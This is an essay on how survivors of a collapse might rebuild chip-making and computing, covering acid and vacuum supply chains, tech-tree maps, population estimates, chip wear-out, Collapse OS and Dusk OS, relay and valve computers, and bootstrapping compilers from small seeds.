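The atomic weights imply that making a kilogram of hydrogen fluoride takes 1.95 kilograms of fluorspar and 2.45 kilograms of sulphuric acid, and leaves 3.4 kilograms of calcium sulphate as waste. The fluorspar has to be nearly free of quartz, since each kilogram of quartz destroys at least 1.3 kilograms of the product. The vessel also has to resist corrosion. Concentrated sulphuric acid hardly affects steel, but damp hydrogen fluoride eats through it, and glass cannot be used either. Nineteenth-century chemists used lead or platinum.

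The sulphuric acid can come from the lead-chamber process, which John Roebuck introduced in Birmingham in 1746, before James Watt's steam engine. Workers burn sulphur, or roast the mineral pyrite, to make sulphur dioxide. They pass this with steam and air into a large box lined with sheet lead, and add a little nitrogen dioxide made from saltpetre. The nitrogen dioxide transfers an oxygen atom to the sulphur dioxide, then regains one from the air and reacts again, so a small amount of saltpetre makes a lot of acid. The chambers produce acid of about 65% concentration, and boiling off water raises this to about 98%.

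| Level | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| Etching acid | Strengths and etching times; wax, lead or plastic containers; treatment of burns with a calcium compound |
| Hydrogen fluoride gas | Proportions, temperature, drawings of the vessel and the absorber, a way to find leaks |
| Fluorspar | Maps of deposits; how to recognise it (a knife scratches it, and it scratches calcite); how to pick out the quartz |
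| Sulphuric acid | Plans of the chamber; a density table, since 65% acid is 1.55 times as dense as water and 98% acid 1.84 times |
| Sulphur or pyrite, saltpetre, sheet lead | Where to find the minerals; how to smelt lead and join the sheets without solder, which the acid attacks |
| Heat and brick | Charcoal burning, kilns, clays that survive high temperatures |

An eighteenth-century town could manage everything on this branch except the purity. Iron and arsenic from the minerals can end up in the acid, so the record also needs instructions for distilling it. The quantities are small enough to make on a bench rather than in a chemical works. Dissolving a one-micrometre layer of oxide from a five-centimetre wafer takes less than a hundredth of a gram of hydrogen fluoride, although real baths waste most of their acid.

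Unlike in Roebuck's time, most sulphur is now a by-product of refining oil and gas, so a modern supplier's handbook might omit pyrite.

### Machines that need other machines

Vacuum pumps depend on a different set of industries. Coating a wafer with aluminium requires about a hundred-millionth of atmospheric pressure. At that pressure a gas molecule travels about five metres between collisions, so the aluminium atoms reach the wafer without hitting gas molecules. A modern laboratory reaches this pressure with two pumps. A rotary pump, whose parts fit to within a few hundredths of a millimetre and whose oil seals the gaps, removes most of the air. A diffusion pump then boils oil or mercury into a jet that sweeps the remaining molecules towards the rotary pump. The oil has to be free of light components that would evaporate into the chamber.

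Survivors without a precision workshop could replace the rotary pump with Hermann Sprengel's design of 1865, in which mercury falling down a narrow glass tube traps bubbles of air and carries them away. Sprengel's pump is slow, but a glassblower can build it without a machinist. An archive should describe both pumps, because nobody knows which craft will survive in a given town.

The machinist's branch is circular, since people use lathes to make lathes. Long Now's *How Hard Would It Be to Restart Civilization From Scratch* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly on a simpler case, in which a smith needs a hammer to make a saw blade and a saw to cut the wood for the hammer. People can start with a cruder version of one of the tools. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits the Sprout-Waldron Company, in the small Pennsylvania town of Muncy, with nearly self-sufficient machine-making. *It's time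 for a self-reproducing machine* explains that machinists can also make their own cutting tools by cutting them from soft steel and hardening them with heat. The hardened tools can then cut more of the soft steel, and when they get blunt, the machinist can soften them, recut the edges and harden them again.

Workers can make an accurate flat surface without having one to copy. They rub iron plates together in pairs, with dye between them to show the high spots, and scrape those spots away. They need three plates because two can end up as a matching dome and hollow. If they scrape the three in every pairing and turn them between rubbings, all three have to come out flat. A page on this method would be more useful to a new workshop than a drawing of a modern milling machine.

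### Maps of the whole tree

The largest hand-made map of technologies is the historical tech tree that the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois presented in 2025. It had more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 connections, according to *The Universal Tech Tree*, Fortier-Dubois's account of the project in Asterisk. Fortier-Dubois collected them mainly from Wikipedia, and checked scholarly works where a claim looked doubtful. A technology was generally included if it had its own Wikipedia page and gave people a new capability, and it was usually dated to its first practical version. Months into the work, Fortier-Dubois was still finding important omissions, including the compass and semiconductors.

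Those totals come to about 1.1 connections per technology. Hydrofluoric acid alone needs fluorspar, sulphuric acid, a resistant vessel and a source of heat, so the tree must be far from a full list of inputs. In *Historical Tech Tree*, an online discussion of the tree opened by the user louisfd94, a reader complained that the tree gave too little weight to metallurgy and precision machining, and that the gas turbine appeared to depend on nothing. This is only one anonymous comment, but a rebuilder would need both metallurgy and machining.

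The main difficulty is that the tree's connections don't all mean the same thing, and adding entries wouldn't fix that. beSpacific's *Historical tech tree* reproduces the project's own description, in which connections include prerequisites, improvements and inspirations. Fortier-Dubois traces the film camera back to the Colt revolver through an astronomer who borrowed the revolving mechanism to photograph Venus, but nobody has to make a revolver before making a film camera. Dates can also mislead. Hourglasses first appear in the fourteenth century, more than a thousand years after blown glass and a few decades after mechanical clocks, but they don't depend on clocks. Dartnell expects industries to develop in a different order the second time, and told 80,000 Hours that the Romans could have built a microscope if someone had told them how.

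Fortier-Dubois also describes technological history as a graph without loops. This works for first inventions, because each had to come after whatever it grew out of. It doesn't work for production, where the lathe and the hammer go round in circles. (The "Tech Tree" in GitHub's archive is a reading list, despite its name.)

*The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, 2026) describes a much larger map. Jansen used a language model to extract six million contributions from 655,000 research papers and connect them to earlier work through 36 million links. In a check of 25 papers, the model found 91% of the contributions that Jansen found by hand. The cost was about ten cents a paper, or some $65,000 for the collection. But the collection began with papers on computational linguistics and grew by following citations, and scientists cite ideas but seldom the factories that made their acid. The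 method might work much better on old chemical engineering handbooks and patents, and it is cheap enough that somebody should try it.

Space engineers have come closer to the right question because they need to know what a colony must import. Slides by the engineer Alex Ellery on NASA's website list materials by function, such as wrought iron or aluminium for parts that resist pulling, and glass or ceramics for insulation. This shows which materials can substitute for each other, which a history generally doesn't.

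*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) sets out an order for building up industry on the Moon. The first machines make gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells. Plastics, rubber and some chemicals follow, then a wider range of chemicals and simple electronic parts, then lithography machines, and finally chips. Until then the colony imports its chips. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and they assume remote-controlled robots and constant help from Earth, so their timetable of a few decades doesn't apply to survivors, though the order may. They add that making nearly everything locally is far easier than making everything, because electronics need such heavy equipment. Survivors could use salvaged chips in place of imports to run the furnaces and pumps of a factory that makes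 new ones.

A map for rebuilders would list recipes, each with all its inputs, its output, the quantities and a quality test. Alternative recipes for the same product would have separate entries. To check the archive, the editors could start by listing what survivors are sure to have, such as clay, wood, salt and scrap steel. They would then add the output of every recipe whose inputs are all on the list, and repeat this step until it adds nothing new. If the only recipe for a lathe requires a lathe, neither the lathe nor anything that depends on it will get onto the list, and the editors would know they needed a page on building a crude lathe by hand.

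### How many people chip-making takes

Even a complete set of recipes needs enough people to carry them out. Published estimates of how many people are needed differ by a factor of more than thirty, and most are acknowledged guesses.

| Source | People | What the figure is for |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Stross, 2010 | 100 million to 1 billion | Keeping up the technology of the day |
| John Q, 2025 | Under 1 billion | Upper bound for a modern economy |
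| *Minimum Population to Support High Tech?*, 2013 | 30 to 50 million | Making the most advanced chips of the day |

Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes a range for that number from Stross, a science-fiction writer. The upper end is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union and the industrial parts of East Asia. He bases the lower end on the number of specialities. In the passage in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he estimates that civil aviation might need half a million people, and that a field with only 500 experts has to train 20 new ones every year, along with their future teachers.

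John Q (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, points out that the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed, apart from some raw materials, and that their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. This is the best grounded of the three, but it only shows that a billion is enough. *Minimum Population to Support High Tech?* (2013) offers its figure as a guess, and adds that there would have to be a city of at least three to five million people. Its most interesting argument is that nobody will spend billions on a factory unless millions of people can afford what it makes.

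That argument is much weaker for a chip of 1970, because a government could pay to have such chips made by the hundred for telephone exchanges and laboratories. East Germany, with fewer than 17 million people, did something similar. Marotz (2021), in *On the way to world class*, recounts that its leaders learned in 1977 that they were up to nine years behind in microelectronics, and turned to industrial espionage and spent billions on research. In 1988 they had a one-megabit memory chip. A research centre made it only in small quantities, and according to the DDR Museum each would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart. A country that size could therefore make a chip far more complex than the 4004 if it didn't care about the price, although East Germany could also trade with the Soviet bloc and copy Western technology.

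Studies of space settlement give much smaller numbers. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compares the working time needed to survive on Mars with the time settlers have available. Larger groups do better because several people can share one object, which leaves less work for each. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) reports the result as 110 people, but this figure covers only survival. The 2024 paper also notes that a typical chip plant employs 2,000 people and suggests a town of 40,000 around it, but such a town buys its acids, gases and machines from elsewhere.

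The estimates differ so much because they depend on two unknown numbers. If making chips and running all the industries they depend on takes S full-time specialists, and a society can spare a share f of its people for that work, it needs a population of S/f. That is 250,000 people with 5,000 specialists and a share of 2%, or 10 million with 50,000 specialists and a share of 0.5%. Nobody has counted S for a 1970-type process, though a complete recipe map would make it possible to try. The share f depends mostly on how many people are needed to grow food.

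Small populations may also lose skills they already have. Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010) quotes an account of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Tasmania, whose people had the simplest toolkit on record when Europeans arrived and had lost some of the tools their ancestors used. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person and most fall short. The average skill changes in each generation by

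−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of people learning from one another. Skill holds steady when N = exp(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 10, that takes about 12,400 people, and if it is 8, about 1,700. Should a written record make copying even a little more accurate, the population needed would fall steeply. But Henrich had hunter-gatherers without writing in mind, archaeologists dispute the Tasmanian case, and no one has measured α or β for growing crystals.

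The evidence suggests that a region of a few thousand people is unlikely to be able to make chips, while one of tens of millions probably could. It is mostly inconclusive for populations in between.

### Heat without easy coal and oil

The first industrial revolution ran largely on coal, and oil became a major fuel only later. People have since used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that a good deal of shallow coal remains in places like China and Russia, so the shortage would be worse in some regions than others. In an essay that Long Now quotes, his answer to whether a society could industrialise without fossil fuels is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

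Electricity would be easier to restore than industrial heat. In the extract in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell imagines people connecting generators to windmills and waterwheels, then building dams and electric railways. Making iron, glass, brick and cement takes a lot of heat, and mirrors that concentrate sunlight cannot easily match a blast furnace and depend on the climate. Dartnell concludes that industry would mostly have to burn fuel, which could be wood. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) highlights his precedent of Brazil, which has a charcoal industry today. Surviving solar panels would help for a while, since they lose only about 1% of their output a year, but making new ones takes much the same processes as making chips.

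Dartnell thinks that wood and renewable electricity would be enough only for a fairly small population. This conflicts less than it seems to with the need for many specialists, because forests limit how many people can live on each square kilometre, while chip-making depends on how many can trade with one another. Ten million people who each use 100 kilograms of new iron a year would need about 5,600 square kilometres of managed woodland to make it, if a tonne of iron takes 0.7 tonnes of charcoal and a hectare yields 1.25 tonnes of charcoal a year. A tonne of firewood per person each year, at five tonnes a hectare, would take another 20,000 square kilometres. Plenty of regions have that much forest, which is roughly the area of Sicily in total, but such a society would need railways or canals before it needed chips.

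Scrap metal would cut the demand for charcoal. Metal remains in ruined buildings, and Dartnell notes that even badly corroded metal is a rich ore. Concrete is much harder to reuse.

Purifying silicon takes a great deal of energy per kilogram, but survivors would need little silicon. At industrial efficiency, smelting and purifying a tonne a year would take an average of only 9 to 15 kilowatts. A modest dam could run a small plant even if it used ten times as much. Nearly all of this energy is electrical, which is the kind Dartnell expects survivors to be able to produce. The smelter also needs charcoal to supply carbon, but only about 0.9 kilograms of carbon per kilogram of silicon.

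A lack of fossil fuels would hurt chip-making mainly through the industries that supply it. Iron, brick and glass would be harder to make. Survivors would also lack sulphur from refineries, petroleum coke for graphite, oil for pumps and plastic for acid bottles. A record written for them has to give an older alternative for each, such as pyrite for the sulphur, wood tar for the coke, mercury for the oil and wax for the plastic.

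### The order in which records become useful

An archivist with limited space should put the records that serve the most branches at the front. Going by the branches above, the order is roughly this:

1. **Heat, minerals and scrap.** How to burn charcoal, build a kiln, recognise ores and sort salvaged metal, with maps of deposits.
2. **Measuring and machining.** Flat plates, screws, lathes, hardened tools, and thermometers checked against known melting points.
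3. **Sulphuric acid and glass.** Then the alkalis and the acids that sulphuric acid makes possible.
4. **Electricity.** Generators, insulated wire, meters and batteries.
5. **Pumps, pure gases, quartz glass, graphite, lenses and photographic plates.** Each has few uses in a poor economy, but chips need all of them.
6. **Silicon and the chip process.**

The first four groups would be useful even to a society that never made a chip, since they also lead to ploughs, fertiliser, medicines and electric light. These other uses matter because people will keep up a skill for generations only if they have a use for it. They are also why many other manuals cover these groups, so a specialist archive on computing could copy that material and concentrate on the last two groups, where tested small-scale instructions are scarce.

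Few survivors would work through the list from the top. A town with a working dam and a machine shop could go straight to pumps and quartz glass. Dartnell has suggested designing the path with several entry points. The practical way to do that is to open every record with a list of what the reader must already have, giving the page that explains how to make each item.

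## Computing before new chips: salvaged machines, relays and valves

Until a region can make chips, its people can keep surviving computers running or build much slower ones from switches that a machine shop or a glassworks could make. Salvage is far easier, and how long it can last depends on which parts fail first.

### How chips wear out

Chips age mainly while they are running. Electrons flowing through a very thin wire push some of its metal atoms along with them, an effect known as electromigration. According to *Microelectronics Reliability* (White and Bernstein, 2008), a handbook from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a gap opens wherever more atoms leave than arrive. The current then heats the narrowed metal beside the gap, so the atoms there move even faster, until the wire breaks. Atoms that pile up elsewhere can touch a neighbouring wire and cause a short circuit.

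The engineer James Black published the standard formula for this kind of wear in 1969:

MTTF = (A / J^n) exp(Ea / kT)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, J is the current per unit of the wire's cross-section, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Ea is the energy an atom needs to move, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin), and A depends on the metal and the shape of the wire. Engineers find A, n and Ea by running test chips hot, at high currents, until they fail. For copper, *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an n of 1 to 2 and an Ea of 0.8 to 1.2 electronvolts. For aluminium, which older chips use, n is 2 to 3.

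Survivors would not know A, but it cancels out when they compare the same wire under two sets of conditions:

new life / old life = (J1/J2)^n × exp[(Ea/k)(1/T2 − 1/T1)]

Cooling a copper wire from 85 °C to 55 °C makes it last 11 to 35 times as long, depending on the activation energy. Halving the current extends its life by a further factor of two to four. Slowing the processor's clock lowers both temperature and current, because a chip draws much of its current when its transistors switch. A salvage manual should therefore explain how to clean a fan and how to change the clock speed on common models.

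Black's equation covers only the wiring, but transistors wear out too. Charge gets trapped in and around the thin oxide under the gate, which raises the voltage needed to turn the transistor on and slows the circuit. In a model that Babu and colleagues describe, this voltage shift grows with time to the power 0.17, so ten years of use cause only about 1.5 times as much shift as one year. Some of the shift reverses when the transistor is off. The oxide can also break down permanently, when defects build up until they form a conducting path through it and the transistor stops working as a switch. White and Bernstein write that no single kind of failure dominates in modern chips, so cooling might extend the life of a whole chip by less than Black's equation suggests.

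Newer chips generally wear out sooner. According to White and Bernstein, chips used to last for decades, but by 2008 manufacturers were designing them to last three to seven years. Babu and colleagues say failures rise steeply at seven to ten years of operation. Custom chips with 90-nanometre features did worse in two cases described in *As Semiconductor Devices Shrink so do their Reliability and Lifetimes*, a set of slides by Condra, Horan and Scofield from Boeing and the US aviation regulator. A telecoms manufacturer lost 10% of its chips within four years, and a maker of monitoring equipment lost 20% within three.

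Those are probably unusually bad cases. The same slides give failure rates of roughly 20 to 50 per billion hours for chips with 250-nanometre features and 100 to 300 for those with 90-nanometre features. Even at 300, only about 5% of chips would fail in twenty years of continuous running, if the rate stayed constant. But the rate starts to climb once the chips wear out. Survivors could put that off by using their machines sparingly. Seven years of continuous running is about 61,000 hours, which would last 84 years at two hours a day. Spare chips that stay switched off hardly wear in this way, though damp can still corrode them.

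### Why the data may go first

A microcontroller, found in washing machines and thermostats, is a small processor on a single chip with its own memory and connections. An old one may well outlast a laptop because it has wide wires and thick oxide, runs cool and needs few other parts. If a laptop had 20 essential parts, each with a 98% chance of surviving a given year, the whole machine would have only a 67% chance.

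Some of those parts are easy to replace. Electrolytic capacitors, the small metal cans that smooth a computer's power supply, contain a liquid that slowly escapes through the seal. Engineers usually assume that a capacitor's life doubles with every 10 °C drop in temperature, so one rated for 2,000 hours at 105 °C should last about 128,000 hours at 45 °C, or nearly 15 years of continuous use. Anyone with a soldering iron can fit a new one. Lithium-ion batteries lose capacity even on the shelf, but a laptop can run without one. Ten lead-acid cells wired in series supply about 20 volts, close to what many laptop chargers provide, though the laptop would need a regulator to keep the voltage steady.

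Data is harder to replace. Flash memory, used in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives (SSDs), stores data as electric charge, which leaks away. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017), which includes measurements on real chips after a day, a month and a year, identifies this leakage as the main source of errors in flash. The industry standard, summarised in slides from Flash Memory Summit (2012), requires consumer SSDs to keep their data without power for a year at 30 °C, and data-centre drives for three months at 40 °C. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* warns customers that they could lose data on data-centre drives after three months.

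These figures are minimums for drives that have already had as much data written to them as their rating allows, as AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains. A lightly used drive should do much better, but the standard gives no figure for one. Newer flash, with its cells stacked in layers, may do worse than the older flat kind. In tests described in *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018), a stacked chip began with fewer errors than a flat one but had more after about two hours. The charge leakage then slowed, so those first hours aren't a reliable guide to how long the data will last.

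The remedy is to rewrite the data before it fades. Solidigm's *Data Retention in Solid-State Drives*, a note on Intel's drives, gives the example of flash that holds data for one year, but keeps it indefinitely if the data is rewritten at least once a year. Survivors with a working computer could copy everything to another drive, check the copy, and copy it back. Switching the drive on is not a safe substitute, because the owner can't easily tell whether the drive has rewritten everything.

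A computer's start-up program is usually in flash as well. After decades in storage, a laptop with a working processor could fail to start because it has lost this program. An archive of salvage software should therefore include start-up programs for common machines, with instructions for writing them back onto the chip. Microcontrollers have the same weakness, but their memory cells are often larger and hold their charge for longer. The maker of the ATmega328, a microcontroller popular with hobbyists, rates its program memory to keep data for 100 years at 25 °C.

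Hard disks store data magnetically, so they don't need regular rewriting in the same way, but their motors, bearings and heads fail. A common specification is 300,000 hours between failures, which implies about 2.9% fail in each year of continuous use. At that rate 55% would still work after twenty years, but the true share would be lower because disks wear out.

### Collapse OS and Dusk OS

An operating system is the basic software that lets people run other programs on a computer. The programmer Virgil Dupras has written two for use after a collapse. He says the single purpose of one of them, Collapse OS, is to preserve people's ability to program microcontrollers. It runs on improvised machines with improvised keyboards and displays, translates programs for many kinds of chip, and can copy itself to another machine. People trying to rebuild the chip industry could use a salvaged microcontroller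 to hold a furnace at a steady temperature or control the speed of a crystal puller, but only if someone could still program it.

In Collapse OS's *Why?*, Dupras distinguishes two stages of collapse. The first begins when the global supply chain breaks and nobody can make modern computers, and the second begins when a particular community's last modern computer stops working. Dupras expects decades between them, and Collapse OS is for the second stage. Dupras expects the supply chain to break before 2030, though the software would be just as useful if that happened much later. Dupras admits that the software would be useless after a mild collapse, or after one so severe that people could think only about staying alive.

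Collapse OS first ran on the Z80, an 8-bit processor from 1976, and now runs on several others. Dupras gives two reasons for choosing such old chips. Many have long pins that people can wire by hand, whereas most modern chips need a purpose-made circuit board. Simple machines are also easier to repair. Two broken Sega Master Systems, a 1980s games console, are more likely to yield one working machine than two broken laptops. Survivors would depend on old stock, since the Z80's manufacturer stopped taking orders for the standalone chip in 2024. Dupras thinks that easily reused 8-bit chips outnumber 16-bit and 32-bit ones, but gives no count. A survey of a few recycling yards would help settle this.

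Dupras adds that a new factory could copy the Z80 fairly easily, because it has only about 9,000 transistors. The Z80 would still be a poor first product. If its transistors were packed as densely as in the 4004, the chip would cover about 47 square millimetres. With 10 defects per square centimetre, fewer than one chip in a hundred would work. A factory with that defect rate would do better to make a smaller processor or split the Z80 among several chips.

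Dupras wrote the first version of Collapse OS in the Z80's own instructions, then rewrote it in Forth, a programming language from around 1970. A Forth programmer builds new commands, called words, out of existing ones. Words pass numbers to each other on a stack, like a pile of plates, so "3 4 +" puts 3 and 4 on the stack and replaces them with 7. Once a few basic words exist in the processor's own instructions, the programmer can write the rest of the language in Forth itself. Collapse OS's *Why Forth?* explains that this lets the system rebuild itself on a very small machine. The earlier version needed about 10 kilobytes of programs and 8 kilobytes of working memory to rebuild itself, and the Forth version needs about the same but gives its user a much more powerful language. Only the basic words have to change much for a different processor.

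Forth's main disadvantage is that it is hard to read, as Dupras concedes. A programmer has to remember what is on the stack at every point. Survivors learning from a printout, with nobody to ask, would find this harder than Dupras does, so the explanations may matter more than the code.

Dusk OS is a larger, 32-bit system for the first stage, when plenty of modern computers still work. The project lists versions of its core for the processors in ordinary PCs, for ARM chips like those in phones, and for two other families. The system can also run programs written in C, a much more widely used language, after some adaptation. It has 930 kilobytes of code and 955 of documentation. At 3,000 characters a page, a community could keep both on paper in about 630 printed pages. The code alone of Vim, a popular text editor, would take about 4,600.

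Despite its small size, it is not hopelessly slow. In a test on Dusk OS's home page, a program that finds prime numbers took 1.23 seconds, compared with 1.22 using the standard compiler GCC at its basic setting and 0.46 with optimisation on. Dupras chose this one small program, so others could fare worse. Dusk OS also runs only one task at a time. This is inconvenient for office work, but it lets an operator keep using a computer with a broken disk controller, as long as no command uses the disk.

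### Programs or libraries?

Many programmers doubt that survivors would want either system. One critic on the forum Hacker News argued that they would mostly need computers to read existing libraries and run existing design software, not to write new programs. The critic plans to store a full copy of NetBSD, an established operating system that runs on many kinds of hardware, and install it on salvaged PCs. In a 2025 debate on frontpage, others said that a depopulated society would need nearly everyone to farm, and that the most urgent computing job might be to keep an old version of Windows running because it controls a piece of infrastructure.

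Dupras agrees with much of this, and accepts in Collapse OS's answers to critics that a simpler society would have far less information to process. Dupras writes that "the goal of Collapse OS is not to save computing, but electronics". The software is for a community that has already secured its food and wants to do more than survive. Another forum user defended the project by referring to the two stages, arguing that NetBSD is a good choice while modern machines work, but that its complexity would make it hard to adapt to a damaged one.

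The critics are probably right about the first few decades, and Dupras is probably right about the period after that. Storage space doesn't force anyone to choose, since the code and documentation of Dusk OS take up less than a fifty-thousandth as much space as a full copy of the English Wikipedia. The scarce resource is people who can use the software. Before a collapse, someone could give a few engineers a pile of scrap and a printed copy of Collapse OS and see how long they take to get a motor controller working.

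Kiwix is the best-known program for reading a library offline. It displays compressed copies of websites on a phone, a laptop or a cheap single-board computer, and can share them with nearby phones over a local wireless link. A Hacker News user recommends keeping Wikipedia on a solar-charged phone and reports that the English edition takes about 103 gigabytes, which would fit on a fingernail-sized memory card. Kiwix also offers books from Project Gutenberg, repair guides and medical articles.

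Wikipedia was not written as a manual, so its article on an acid may give the reaction without the dimensions of the vessel. Its footnotes also cite books and websites that survivors might not have. The collection would be useless in Dupras's second stage, because unpacking a Kiwix file takes more memory than the 64 kilobytes that a Z80 can address at once. A community should therefore use its last good computers to print the most important articles or save them as plain text.

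A language model, a program that generates text using patterns learned from existing text, could answer questions that no single article covers. A small model contains about 8 billion numbers, which take up 4 gigabytes at four bits each, so it can run on an ordinary laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. The laptop must read nearly all of those numbers to produce each piece of a word. With memory that supplies 50 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most about 12 pieces a second, which is slow but usable. It would draw tens of watts while generating text, compared with a few watts for a phone displaying an article.

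The model's file is about one twenty-fifth the size of the Wikipedia copy and doesn't hold the articles word for word, so the model may get a detail wrong in a fluent answer that gives no sign of the mistake. Today a reader can check the detail elsewhere. A survivor might discover the mistake only when a batch of silicon failed, for example because the model had confused hydrogen chloride gas with hydrochloric acid. Errors would also add up over a long process, as failed steps do in a chip factory. A mistake in the instructions for handling hydrofluoric acid could kill somebody.

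A safer approach is to use the model to find the right article, explain an unfamiliar word or translate a passage, while the reader takes every temperature and quantity from the stored text. This only works if the library is on the same machine and the people using it know why they must check.

### Relays

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet operates. Current through a coil of wire pulls an iron lever, which pushes springy metal contacts together or apart. Engineers can combine relay contacts in the same ways as transistors, and two relays can add two binary digits. The sum digit is 1 only when exactly one input is 1, so its wiring is the same as for a staircase light with a switch at each end. The carry digit is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it needs two contacts in series. A relay can store a digit if its coil is wired through its own contact. A short pulse then turns the relay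 on, and it stays on until something breaks the circuit.

In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, a programmable computer with about 2,600 relays. More than half of them, 1,408, were memory, which stored 64 numbers of 22 binary digits each. Zuse punched the programs into strips of film. A survivor could punch them into stiff paper instead and read them back by eye.

Relays need only iron, copper, insulation and a little silver for the contacts, so a town with a machine shop could make them long before it could make a chip. A record should give the wire thickness, number of turns, contact gap and spring force, and explain how to soften the iron so that it doesn't stay magnetised. It also needs a complete wiring list and a test for each part of the machine. Sparks gradually burn the contacts, and a relay that moves five times a second will move 158 million times in a year.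 The designer can reduce this damage by moving the relays only when no current is flowing through their contacts, so that the sparks occur instead at a few easily replaced contacts on a rotating drum.

### Valves

A vacuum valve, or vacuum tube, can switch a current as a relay does, but it has no moving parts. Inside an airless glass bulb, a heated piece of metal gives off electrons, which flow to a positively charged plate. A negative voltage on a wire grid between the metal and the plate stops the flow. The University of Cambridge's EDSAC, which ran its first programs in 1949, had about 3,000 valves.

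| | Z3 | EDSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | About 2,600 relays | About 3,000 valves |
| Memory at first | 64 numbers of 22 binary digits | 512 numbers of 17 binary digits |
| One addition | 0.8 seconds | 0.0015 seconds |
| One multiplication | 3 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| Power | 4 kilowatts | 12 kilowatts |
| Energy per addition | 3,200 joules | 18 joules |

EDSAC drew three times as much power as the Z3 but used less than 1% as much energy for each addition. A salvaged chip is far faster and more efficient than either. A Z80 running at 4 megahertz adds two 16-digit binary numbers in under three millionths of a second, about 500 times as fast as EDSAC, on roughly one watt. Nobody with a working microcontroller would build a valve computer to do arithmetic. A recovering society would more likely make valves for radios and telephone amplifiers, which would also give it the parts for a computer.

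A valve computer also needs very reliable valves. If each lasted 3,000 hours on average, a machine with 3,000 of them would lose one every hour. ENIAC, an American computer of 1945 with about 18,000 valves, lost one roughly every two days, or one per 860,000 valve-hours. At that rate a machine the size of EDSAC would run for about 12 days between failures. ENIAC's engineers achieved this partly by running the heaters below their normal voltage and leaving them on, since many valves fail when switched on. A record should include both practices, because a reader might not guess them from a circuit diagram.

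Valves are much harder to make than relays, but much easier than chips. The workshop needs the vacuum pumps used for coating wafers with aluminium, along with fine tungsten or nickel wire and a metal that expands at the same rate as glass, so that the bulb doesn't crack where the wires enter. Workers have to bake the bulb and heat the metal inside while pumping, to drive out trapped gas. They then evaporate a little barium onto the glass to absorb any gas released later. The French radio amateur Claude Paillard has made working valves by hand in a home workshop, with parts whose spacing he could judge by eye. A film of that work, with every size and temperature written down, would help a rebuilder more than textbooks on valve theory.

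Memory would be a separate problem, because storing every binary digit in valves would take thousands more of them. EDSAC instead stored them as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury about a metre and a half long. A pulse took about a millisecond to reach the far end, where a quartz crystal turned it back into an electrical signal and the circuit sent it round again. The speed of sound in mercury changes with temperature, so the record has to specify the tubes' temperature as well as their length. It should also explain how to cut the crystals.

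## Getting from printed code to working software

A newly built computer can do nothing without a program, and almost every program in an archive needs another program before it can run. The builders of EDSAC, a 1949 valve computer, solved this by wiring 31 instructions into telephone switches. When an operator pressed a button, the machine copied the instructions into its memory and followed them to read a longer program from punched paper tape. Bootstrapping means building up software in stages like this, starting from a program small enough to enter by hand.

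The worst circularity today is in compilers, the programs that translate programming languages into the numeric instructions a processor runs. *live-bootstrap* (Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux, 2021) points out that nearly every C compiler is written in C, which is also the language of most operating systems. A survivor with a complete printout of GCC, the standard free compiler, would therefore need a C compiler to use it. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) notes that GCC has also required a C++ compiler since 2013, and that the standard library that goes with it has required Python since 2018.

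Programmers normally avoid the problem by copying a finished compiler from another computer. Survivors with a salvaged PC and a readable disk should do the same, so an archive should contain finished compilers for every common processor. Survivors would need to start from nothing only if those copies were missing or damaged, or if the processor was a new design.

The method for starting from nothing comes from the bootstrappable builds movement, whose main concern is security. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a tampered compiler can put hidden instructions into every later version of itself, where nobody reading the source code would find them. Guix, a Linux system, used to start from about 250 megabytes of compiled programs, too much for anyone to inspect. Its developers wanted a starting point that a person could check by hand, which survivors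 would also want. Štikonas and colleagues mention a collapse of the internet as one reason to care about their project.

### From a few hundred bytes to GCC

stage0 is a set of very small programs that ends with a simple C compiler, and live-bootstrap continues from there to a working Linux system. The seed is the part that someone has to supply as raw numbers. Its published size varies. oriansj, in *stage0-posix*, gives 256 bytes, Janneke gives 357 for ordinary PCs, and Faase (2025), in *Reviewing live-bootstrap*, gives 280. These probably refer to different versions and different starting programs, but even the largest would fit on one printed page. A message on a LibrePlanet (2021) mailing list puts the work at about two hours to enter the seeds with switches, or two days to verify them by hand.

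The main seed is a program called hex0, which turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Hexadecimal counts in sixteens, using the letters A to F for the digits above nine. When hex0 reads "74", it multiplies 7 by 16, adds 4 and outputs a byte with the value 116. It ignores anything on a line after a semicolon or a hash sign, so the programmer can explain each instruction beside it. It does nothing else, but a program is a series of bytes, so someone with enough patience could write any program this way. The first job is to run hex0 on its own listing and check that the output matches the seed.

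The next few programs each remove some drudgery. Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues (2021), in *parts.rst*, give samples of the same code at four levels. One of its instructions jumps ahead if two numbers are equal:

| Language | What the programmer types | How the jump works |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | 74 14 | The programmer counts the 20 bytes to the destination |
| hex1 | 0F84 %b | The computer counts the bytes to a place marked "b" |
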